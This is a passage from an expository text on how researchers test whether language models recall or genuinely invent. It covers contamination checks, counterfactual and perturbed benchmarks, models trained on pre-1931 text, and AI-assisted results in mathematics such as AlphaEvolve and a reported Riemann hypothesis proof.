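The most direct method is to look for the test questions in the training data. Brown, Mann and colleagues did this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They flagged test questions that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text, then compared GPT-3's scores with and without those questions. A much higher score on the flagged questions would have suggested recall, but on most tests the difference was small. This kind of search misses reworded or translated questions. Outsiders can rarely run one, because the leading companies keep their training data private.

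Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, turned the same kind of search into a score for a piece of writing, called the Creativity Index. It measures how much of a text someone could assemble from runs of words already on the web. For a minimum length L, a program finds every run of L or more words that also appears in a large collection of web pages. The L-uniqueness of the text is the share of its words that fall outside all of those runs. The index adds up the L-uniqueness for a range of lengths, which in *CreativityPrism* (2025) runs from 5 to 12:

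index = uniq(5) + uniq(6) + … + uniq(12)

Take the 12-word sentence "At the end of the day, penguins ironed the admiral's damp maps." Suppose the web pages contain "at the end of the day" but no other run of five or more words from the sentence.

| Minimum length L | Words inside a matching run | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 12 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6 of 12 | 0.5 |
| 7 to 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 for each length |

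The index is 0.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 7, out of a possible 8. If the whole sentence were on the web, the index would be 0.

The penguin sentence scores well because it is nonsense, so the index is a poor test of problem-solving. It would also give an old proof in fresh wording a higher score than a new idea in stock phrases. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the index more narrowly, to measure originality in phrasing.

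Lu and colleagues compared texts by professional writers and historical figures with texts by models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. The human texts scored 66.2% higher on average for linguistic creativity. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no reliable difference. When the researchers also counted close paraphrases as matches with existing text, the human lead in novel writing grew from 52.2% to 102.5%, so the models' overlap with existing text went beyond repeating common phrases word for word.

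*The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight* on Lu and colleagues' measure, but a gap of that size can come from a plainer style and does not show that *Twilight* is a copy. Lu and colleagues accept that overlap does not prove that a model memorized a particular document. Their method also does not work for GPT-4, because its training data went well beyond their collection of web pages. They compared its writing with text from three other models instead, which measures how much models resemble each other rather than how much GPT-4 took from people.

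### Questions newer than the model

A model cannot have memorized the answer to a question that did not exist when its training ended. In *LiveCodeBench* (2024), Jain, Han and colleagues collected programming-contest problems and recorded their dates. A coding model from DeepSeek did much worse on LeetCode problems that appeared after the model's release in late 2023 than on earlier ones. The sudden drop suggests that the model had been recalling answers to the earlier problems, because harder contests would have lowered every model's score at the same time.

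Researchers can also write new questions that closely resemble an old test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 problems to match the difficulty of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models lost little. The models most likely to reproduce GSM8K's wording tended to lose more, which is good evidence that memory had raised their GSM8K scores.

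The hidden puzzles in ARC serve the same purpose. But none of these tests can show that the method is new. A contest problem written last week may be solvable with a trick published decades ago, and students learn such tricks when they train for contests.

### Changing names and numbers

Researchers can produce any number of new questions by changing the details of an old one. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with placeholders for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. A model that has learned the method should do about equally well on every version. If it does better on the originals than on nearly all the new versions, it probably remembers the originals.

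Most of the models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names did. GPT-4o's score barely dropped. In a second test, the researchers added an irrelevant remark that sounded relevant. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Every model did worse on problems like this, including o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

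The kiwi mistake looks more like a habit than a memory of one particular answer. Pupils make the same mistake because they learn to use every number in a word problem. In a French experiment from around 1980, many children who were told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats used those numbers to work out the captain's age. A small drop in score after a change of numbers is also ambiguous, since the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. A model whose score holds steady has learned, rather than invented, a procedure that works for other numbers.

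### Changing a convention

New numbers leave the remembered method intact. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues instead changed a rule, so that the familiar answer became wrong. The shuffled alphabets and altered riddles rely on the same idea. One of their 11 counterfactual tasks was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and counts in nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 62:

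1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 100.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100, which in base 10 is 25 + 56 = 81. A solver who adds these numbers as if they were in base 10 gets 89, which cannot be right because base 9 has no digit 9.

A model might also fail because it did not understand the new rule. The researchers checked for this with easier questions, such as what comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but it was much less accurate at adding in base 9 than in base 10, where it was nearly perfect. It showed a similar gap on most of the other tasks, which included chess with the knights and bishops swapped. It still got some of the altered problems right, so it was not only reciting.

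The gap shows that GPT-4 depended on practice, but people do too. Someone who has used base 10 since childhood would also add more slowly in base 9 and make more mistakes, though most adults would manage with a pencil and enough time. A fair comparison would therefore give people and models the same altered task and let both write out their working.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that tasks like base-9 addition are easier than the word "counterfactual" suggests, because the question states everything the solver needs and the solver only has to work forwards. In a fuller sense, a counterfactual question asks how a particular event would have turned out if one thing had been different, when part of what happened is hidden from the solver.

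They tested this with short computer programs. One of them takes a known number x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8:

- If x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x.
- If x is more than 15, it returns x + r when r is less than 5, and r × x otherwise.

Suppose it returned −4 when x was 10. What would it have returned if x had been 20? The solver first has to work backwards from r − 10 = −4 to find that r is 6. Keeping r at 6 and changing x to 20 then gives 6 × 20 = 120. The easier version gives the solver the value of r, which is 6.

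The table shows how often three models gave exactly the right answers when the value was hidden:

| Model | Basic programs | Longer programs | Three hidden values | Programs with "while" loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

When the question revealed the hidden values, reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect. The comparison is well controlled because the program stays the same and only the need to work backward to those values is removed. The researchers also generated the programs from templates, so the models are unlikely to have seen published answers they could remember.

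The scoring was strict, however. When several hidden values fit the same result, a model had to list every answer that could follow. With partial credit, o4-mini's score on the basic programs rises from 76.2% to 91.1%, so some of the apparent weakness in reasoning was a failure to list every possibility.

Limits on answer format, such as the ten tokens Stevenson and colleagues allowed, can also lower a model's score. To separate such effects from recall, researchers can add a version of the problem that is as long and awkward as the altered one but keeps the familiar answer correct. If a model fails only when the familiar answer is wrong, memory is the likelier cause.

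### Training a model on invented data

All these methods involve some guesswork about what was in a model's training data. Researchers avoid this by training a small model only on data they invented.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, did this for open-ended tasks. One task resembles a set of families that the model never sees in full. The training data consist of short lines that name two siblings and then their parent. If Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee are all children of Pat, the model might see "Ann, Bob, Pat" and "Cal, Dee, Pat". It should then produce lines such as "Ann, Cal, Pat", which are correct but were not in the data. The researchers count only distinct lines of this kind:

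score = (distinct outputs that are correct and not in the training data) / (all outputs)

Suppose a model writes 100 lines and 40 are correct. If 25 of those copy the training data and 5 of the remaining 15 are repeats, the score is 10%. Incorrect, copied and repeated lines all lower the score. Neither the Creativity Index nor a test with one right answer can penalize all three.

Models trained in the usual way, to predict one token at a time, did worse than models trained to predict several tokens together. The researchers attribute this to the need to choose the parent before naming two of the children, although the parent comes last on the line. They also found that starting each training example with a random string, and giving the model a new one when it wrote, could produce variety without raising the temperature. Inventing a line about a family is a very simple kind of combination,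 and it is unclear how far the results apply to models thousands of times larger.

Controlled data can also test whether a model infers hidden causes. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks on sequences of number pairs that follow the rule

y = βx + u

In the equation y = βx + u, β stays the same within a sequence, while the disturbance u differs from pair to pair. The network has to estimate β from the examples, work out u for one chosen pair, and predict what y would have been for that pair with a different x. If β is 2 and the pair is x = 3, y = 7, then u is 1, and changing x to 5 while keeping u the same gives y = 11.

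A small GPT-2-type network came close to the best possible accuracy on sequences it had not seen. More varied training data reduced its errors, even when the test sequences came from a different distribution. The network could not have memorized the answers, because each new sequence has its own numbers. However, the researchers had trained it on this type of problem, so it had already learned a general procedure and did not have to devise one.

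A model can predict well without finding the rule behind the data. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about them, but the researchers found that it had inferred a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong.

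Larger models need too much text for anyone to invent all of it, so researchers control only the last phase of training. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used Boden's three kinds of creativity to design mathematics problems. A model practises on one set of problems and then attempts others that differ from them in a known way:

- Exploring means using a practised method on a harder problem of the same type.
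- Combining means joining two methods that the model has practised only separately.
- Transforming means finding a different method, because the practised one no longer works well.

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10 one by one is easy, but adding those from 1 to a billion calls for a new approach, such as pairing the first number with the last. Reinforcement learning made models from Alibaba's Qwen family clearly better at exploring, but it helped much less with combining and hardly at all with transforming.

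Vashishtha and colleagues found more transfer with a similar design. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on programs with simple "if" conditions. Its exact score rose from 17.9% to 36.3% on programs with three hidden values, and from 3.3% to 8.1% on programs with loops. It also improved on math word problems. The type of training affected how far the skill carried over. A copy trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions improved less on programs with three hidden values, got slightly worse on loops, and did not improve on the word problems.

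In both studies, "new" means new since the last phase of training. The Qwen models had already read a large part of the web, which surely includes programs with loops and the trick of pairing numbers. A model that succeeds may therefore be using a method it had already seen, at the right moment. A failure is more informative because it shows that the practice did not lead the model to the method, even though the method was probably in its training data.

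### Tracing an answer to its sources

Another approach starts from the answer and estimates which documents contributed to it. Researchers cannot retrain a large model millions of times, leaving out one document each time, so they approximate the effect with a calculation called an influence function:

influence of document d on answer a ≈ ∇ log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ log p(d)

Each ∇ term describes which small changes to the model's parameters would make the answer, or the document, more probable. H describes how sharply the training error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If the changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable, the document has a positive influence on the answer.

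In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each document in a sample of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics questions, they almost never did. For slope questions, such as finding the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8), which is (8 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 3, the influential documents tended to explain or program the calculation with other numbers. The same documents also tended to influence answers to other slope questions.

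This is good evidence that the models did not look up stored answers to these questions. It cannot rule out a stored answer entirely, because the relevant document may lie outside the sample and the calculation is approximate. The models learned the procedure from people, as a pupil learns it from a teacher. Both apply a known method to new numbers, which is not creative problem-solving. Learning the method from others counts no more against a model than against a pupil.

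### Models that know nothing after a given date

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test that would come closer to measuring invention. Developers would train a model only on text written up to 1911 and see whether it could develop general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Because the examiners already know the theory, they could test the model on a concept that is new to it without having to invent one themselves.

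A cheaper method is to disguise a known discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms. But a modern model has been trained on text about the discovery and may still recognize it, much as a student may recognize the fortress problem in the tumour problem.

Several groups have now trained models on old text. The largest of these models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language created some 60 years after its training data ends. They put a few example programs in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts at each task. Talkie solved only tasks that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In its best result,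 it was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This small edit required recognizing that decoding reverses encoding, and the model had probably never read any computer code before the test.

The main threat to such tests is leakage, in which later knowledge gets into the training text. This can happen when a library scans an old book with a modern introduction or records the wrong date. Talkie's answers included the fact that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Fine-tuning can also introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to rate Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it.

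Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the text. When they taught the model to answer questions, they used only answers made of words from a historical passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They then measured how much descriptions of historical events surprised the model:

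surprise = −log₂ p(description) / length in bytes

A model that gives a 100-byte description of an event a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰ scores 0.9 bits per byte, and a higher score means the model predicted the text less well. Models trained on old text had higher scores for events after their cutoff than for earlier ones, while the scores of the modern Llama 3.1 8B changed little. This suggests that the cutoffs mostly kept later text out of the training data. But an average over many events could hide a few leaked pages, and one page about relativity might be enough to spoil Hassabis's test.

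According to 张, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it evidence that later led to quantum theory and relativity. The evidence included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the idea. Mostly it imitated the language of old physics without explaining the evidence.

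One apt sentence among many failures may be luck, especially when the reader knows what to look for. Hla had also included Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which someone in a closed elevator cannot tell gravity from acceleration. This gave the model one of the central ideas of general relativity, so, as with BACON, the people who set the problem had already supplied part of the solution.

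The failures are weak evidence too, because these models are poor at much easier tasks. Luo and colleagues gave several of them multiple-choice questions from school science, on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
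| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Some of the questions assume knowledge that nobody had when Talkie's training texts were written. When Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a twin trained on modern web pages, removing these questions roughly halved the gap between them. Poor transcription of scanned books accounts for some of the rest. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. A model that struggles with school science is unlikely to discover general relativity, so its failure to do so would be weak evidence about the limits of language models in general.

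In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a better model of the same kind would also fail. Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deductions from those axioms. Zahavy holds that Einstein had too little data to infer the axioms of general relativity from a pattern, and could not have deduced them because they were the starting point. That leaves abduction, which means proposing a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy thinks language models have no mechanism for abduction and would need a realistic internal simulation of the physical world.

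This argument is stronger about history than about machines. The history shows that general relativity took more than fitting a curve to measurements. But a model trained on text learns from accounts of how earlier scientists came to propose their explanations, as well as from measurements, and it could imitate their approach. Hassabis's test would show whether this imitation ever produces a good new axiom.

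A model trained up to 1911 would have earlier work to build on, as Einstein did. By then Einstein had published the idea behind the elevator experiment, Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time in a single geometry, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Nearly every physicist had access to the same material and did not find general relativity. If a model also failed to find it, calling that a failure of machines would be what Papert called the "superhuman human fallacy". Physicists could also ask for new measurements when the published work was not enough, so a fair test would let the model request any experiment that was possible at the time.

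## New results in mathematics and science

An AI system cannot have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so a correct solution to an open problem is new. But it can be hard to know whether a problem is open. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, and a website tracks which remain open. Of 32 AI solutions to these questions that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked, 14 had already appeared in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The mathematician who runs the website called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because people had already published the answers.

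This risk is much smaller for the famous problems that AI systems solved in late 2026, because specialists had followed those problems for decades. Mathematicians are now asking whether the solutions combine known methods or introduce new concepts. AI systems have a weaker record in fields where nobody can check an idea quickly.

### Proposing candidates and checking them

A language model that proposes thousands of bad ideas for every good one can still be useful if a computer can find the good one automatically. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach in FunSearch, which they described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023).

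One of their problems generalizes the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians want to know how large such a collection can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496.

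FunSearch prompted the model to write a short function, rather than list cards. The function gave each card a priority. A fixed program then went through the cards in order of priority and added each one to a collection unless it completed a set. The function's score was the size of this collection. FunSearch saved the best functions, showed some of them to the model and prompted it to write a better one. After a very large number of attempts, FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards.

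### How AlphaEvolve saved one multiplication

FunSearch evolved one short function at a time. Its successor, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), can edit whole programs. AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly and can often save time by replacing a multiplication with a few additions.

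Complex numbers provide a small example of the trick. The usual way to multiply a + bi by c + di takes four multiplications:

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

Multiplying two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, requires no more than three real multiplications: ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). The first two give the real part, ac − bd, and subtracting both from the third gives the imaginary part, ad + bc.

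In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices using seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two arrangement of smaller blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Methods that used 46 already existed, but they work only when xy equals yx, which is true of numbers but generally false of blocks. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48, works for complex numbers and does not require xy to equal yx.

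Finding such a method means breaking up a table of numbers, T, which records how the entries of the two matrices contribute to the result. A method with R multiplications is a way of writing T as a sum of R simple pieces:

T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

In each piece, u states which entries of the first matrix to add together, v does the same for the second matrix, and w states where to use their product. The search went as follows:

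1. People wrote a starting program that guesses the pieces at random and adjusts them to bring their sum closer to T. They also wrote an evaluator to score programs.
2. AlphaEvolve put the current program into a prompt, along with earlier versions and their scores. Google's Gemini models suggested changes to the code.
3. The evaluator ran each new program and measured how few pieces it needed to reproduce T exactly. For four-by-four matrices, this means matching all 4,096 numbers in the table.
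4. AlphaEvolve stored the program with its score, and used the better programs in later prompts.

The winning program came from 15 rounds of changes to its starting values, its method of adjustment and the way it measured error. When it ran, it found the 48 multiplications.

The language models therefore never wrote down the method themselves. They suggested improvements to the search for it, drawing on what people have written about numerical programming. The evaluator only identified which changes worked, so that later proposals could build on them. In the developers' own comparisons, results got worse when AlphaEvolve kept returning to the starting program instead of building on its successes, and when it used only a small language model, so good selection and good proposals both mattered. People chose the problem, the table T and the score. In Boden's terms, this was exploration, because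 the search could find any method of the right form but could not change the form.

### Checking a proof

A proof has no obvious score, so a system needs a different kind of checker. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Lean checks whether every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). People can also split a problem into parts, solve them separately and combine the solutions knowing that each part is correct (Quanta Magazine, *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, 2026). A model can therefore make progress on a long proof before the whole proof works.

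Lean can verify a proof but cannot check that the theorem entered is the intended one. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers at once, many with machine-checked files. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 such files did not state the theorem claimed in the paper, and that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted that several AI results without Lean proofs had to be retracted, but none with Lean proofs did.

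A proof checker also does not measure novelty, since a copied proof passes as easily as an original one. Somebody has to understand a proof to find out what is new in it.

### The idea behind the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, roughly as if each number x had a 1 in ln x chance of being prime. This rule predicts about 78,628 primes up to a million, and there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the difference between the predicted and actual counts up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. By October 2026, AI had proved a weaker version, which allows much larger differences.

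On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes the main idea. It adapts an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the problem that uses polynomials instead of whole numbers. That version requires showing that certain equations do not have too many solutions in a finite number system. In outline, Stepanov's argument runs:

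1. Build a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, but not everywhere.
2. Arrange for each solution to be a repeated root. For example, 2 is a root of (x − 2)³ three times over.
3. Use the fact that a polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats. If each of N solutions is a root m times, then N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D / m.

If the polynomial has degree 1,000, there could be 1,000 solutions if each is a root only once, but at most 50 if each is a root 20 times. The argument therefore depends on making each solution a root many times without raising the degree too much.

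Mathematicians detect repeated roots of a polynomial by differentiating it. For example, 2 is a root of (x − 2)³ and also of its first and second derivatives. But a whole number such as 12 has no derivative, so the argument doesn't obviously carry over to ordinary primes. Alpöge compares the difficulty to that of differentiating whole numbers.

The new proof replaces repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repeat. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Claude suggested using about √X lifts to count primes up to X, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

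The main correspondences resemble those in any other analogy:

| Stepanov's argument (source) | The new proof (target) |
|---|---|
| Polynomials | Whole numbers |
| Solutions of an equation | Primes up to X |
| One repeat of a root | One theta lift |
| Number of repeats | Length of the chain, about √X |

Alpöge supplied part of the analogy himself. He had been trying to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, one of them new, and he guided the work to a setting that resembled that problem. From then on, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him, and the suggestion about the chain was one of tens like it. By his account, a person chose much of the source and the target, and the model worked out how they corresponded in far more detail than solvers do in any laboratory test of analogy. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but he describes his own part fairly specifically.

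The idea had other recent sources. The letter's timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method, so Alpöge and Claude were partly building on work that another company's AI had published weeks earlier, much as AlphaEvolve builds on its own best programs.

### A faster algorithm and a counterexample

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest network that connects a set of points, such as towns linked by cable, when the cost of every possible link is known. Computer scientists had long wanted an algorithm that always finds one in linear time, meaning that doubling the size of the problem roughly doubles the work. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented such an algorithm in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026).

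The new algorithm's practical gain is tiny. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a linear-time algorithm that made random choices already existed. The best algorithm without randomness was slower than linear time only by a factor of the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most about 4 for any network that would fit in a computer. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved was as fast as possible, without knowing how fast that was. If the new algorithm works by comparing edge weights, as theirs does, then theirs must run in linear time too. People had searched for decades for an idea that would settle whether linear time was possible without randomness.

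Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra), with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked, simplified and clarified the work. Their statement is stronger evidence about who had the ideas than a company's announcement would be, because researchers normally gain by claiming credit for themselves.

The invariant subspace problem, which an Anthropic model settled in December, asks whether every operation of a certain kind must leave some part of a space in place. If a globe turns about its axis, for example, points on the axis stay on it, and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane. The problem concerns a space with infinitely many dimensions, in which each point is an endless list of numbers. One simple operation shifts every number along by one place:

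(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …)

This operation also leaves part of the space in place, because a list that starts with 0 still starts with 0 afterwards. The question was whether any operation leaves no part in place except the trivial ones, which are the whole space and the single point zero. The model constructed one that does. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes the construction as a stack of small shifting blocks, linked so that together they leave no such subspace in place.

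Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such operations in the 1980s, but for a broader class of spaces, in which distances need not behave as they do in ordinary geometry. So the model had examples of solutions to a similar problem, but none for the space in question. What it had read about that space may well have misled it, because in 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville had each posted a paper that claimed to prove that no counterexample exists. A model that repeated the latest literature would have been more likely to give that answer.

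The Lean files for this result have 3,753 lines. Go Check Yourself rebuilt them and ran them through three proof checkers. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a full explanation of the construction for human readers.

### Known methods or new concepts

In March 2026, before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Tao said in an interview that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge's description of the proof mostly fits the second, because the proof connects Stepanov's method and theta lifts, which both already existed. Boden would call this combinational creativity, but that does not mean it was easy, since both had been available for decades before anyone found the connection.

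Nobody knows yet whether the rest of the proof contains new concepts. Williams considers it too long, too broad and too rough to judge. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms. They may soon have a human proof to compare with this one. Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted more than 900 pages of a different argument without AI, though the draft still has gaps.

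Another result from November supports the view that AI proofs reuse old methods. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no similarly short calculation exists for the permanent. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture.

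After a first look, Aaronson thought that the two proofs used similar techniques. Both compress the problem in a difficult way and then finish with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor made it famous in 1891, when he showed how to take a list of endless strings of digits and build a string that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so that it cannot be on the list. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a large research programme developed to attack this problem.

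A proof can be new even if its final step is old, and any new concept would probably be in the compression. It is also hard to tell why the two proofs are similar. Models from different companies often produce the same everyday ideas, but two mathematicians may also find the same proof because it is the most natural one.

The best candidate for a new concept comes from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in OpenAI's October release. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can find even a slightly better approximation than known methods do. Proofs in this area rely on codes, which spread a message with so much repetition that reading a few places reveals most errors. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for most of her career. In text messages quoted by her husband, Aaronson (2026), she wrote that the proof "invents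 a completely new bizarre code" and that it was neither of the standard ones.

Moshkovitz knows the subject well enough to recognize an unfamiliar code, but she was giving her first impression of a paper she also found very badly written. She thought there might be a proof that used a more natural, known code. If so, the new code would be original but unnecessary. It would become good evidence of transformational creativity if other researchers needed it for their own problems.

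The same release contained a new method for multiplying large matrices, which Aaronson describes as completely different from earlier approaches. The work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as a power of n. That power is 3 for the school method, 2.81 for Strassen's and 2.79 for AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method applied recursively. The best known power before October was about 2.37, and the new method lowers it to 2.25. AlphaEvolve saved one multiplication within a known kind of method, but with this result models now seem able to do more than refine the approach they are given. A different approach may still be a new arrangement of familiar concepts, however.

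Some mathematicians think that counting solved problems misses the most creative part of their work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that the theorem he considers his second best is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. The creative work had gone into the definitions, so it would not show up in a list of hard theorems. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that mathematics aims at understanding, and that people who lack it cannot work out which answers they need.

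In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) suggests judging a person's contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could have done. What remains might be choosing the problem, restating it in a decisive way or creating a concept. For the Riemann proof, this would leave Alpöge with the choice of setting and part of the analogy. For the spanning-tree algorithm, it would leave the three researchers with little more than the choice of problem and the responsibility for checking the answer. But the rule gives no fixed boundary, because the amount to subtract grows with every new model.

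### Research ideas that take months to check

Most scientific ideas can't be checked by software the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. A proposed experiment may look brilliant and still fail, and somebody has to run it to find out. Researchers have therefore often asked experts to rate ideas before anyone tries them.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 language model researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal on a set topic, such as how to make a model's answers more factual. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and Si chose the best of the AI's ideas by hand to form a third group. The team put all the proposals into the same format and style, and 79 experts rated them on a ten-point scale without knowing who had written them.

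| Average rating | People's ideas | AI's ideas | AI's ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's ideas scored reliably higher for novelty than the human writers' ideas. The comparison may understate what people can do, because most of the writers came up with an idea just for the study instead of submitting one they had already been developing. The system also had many more ideas to choose from. It generated 4,000 on each topic and ranked the roughly 200 that remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

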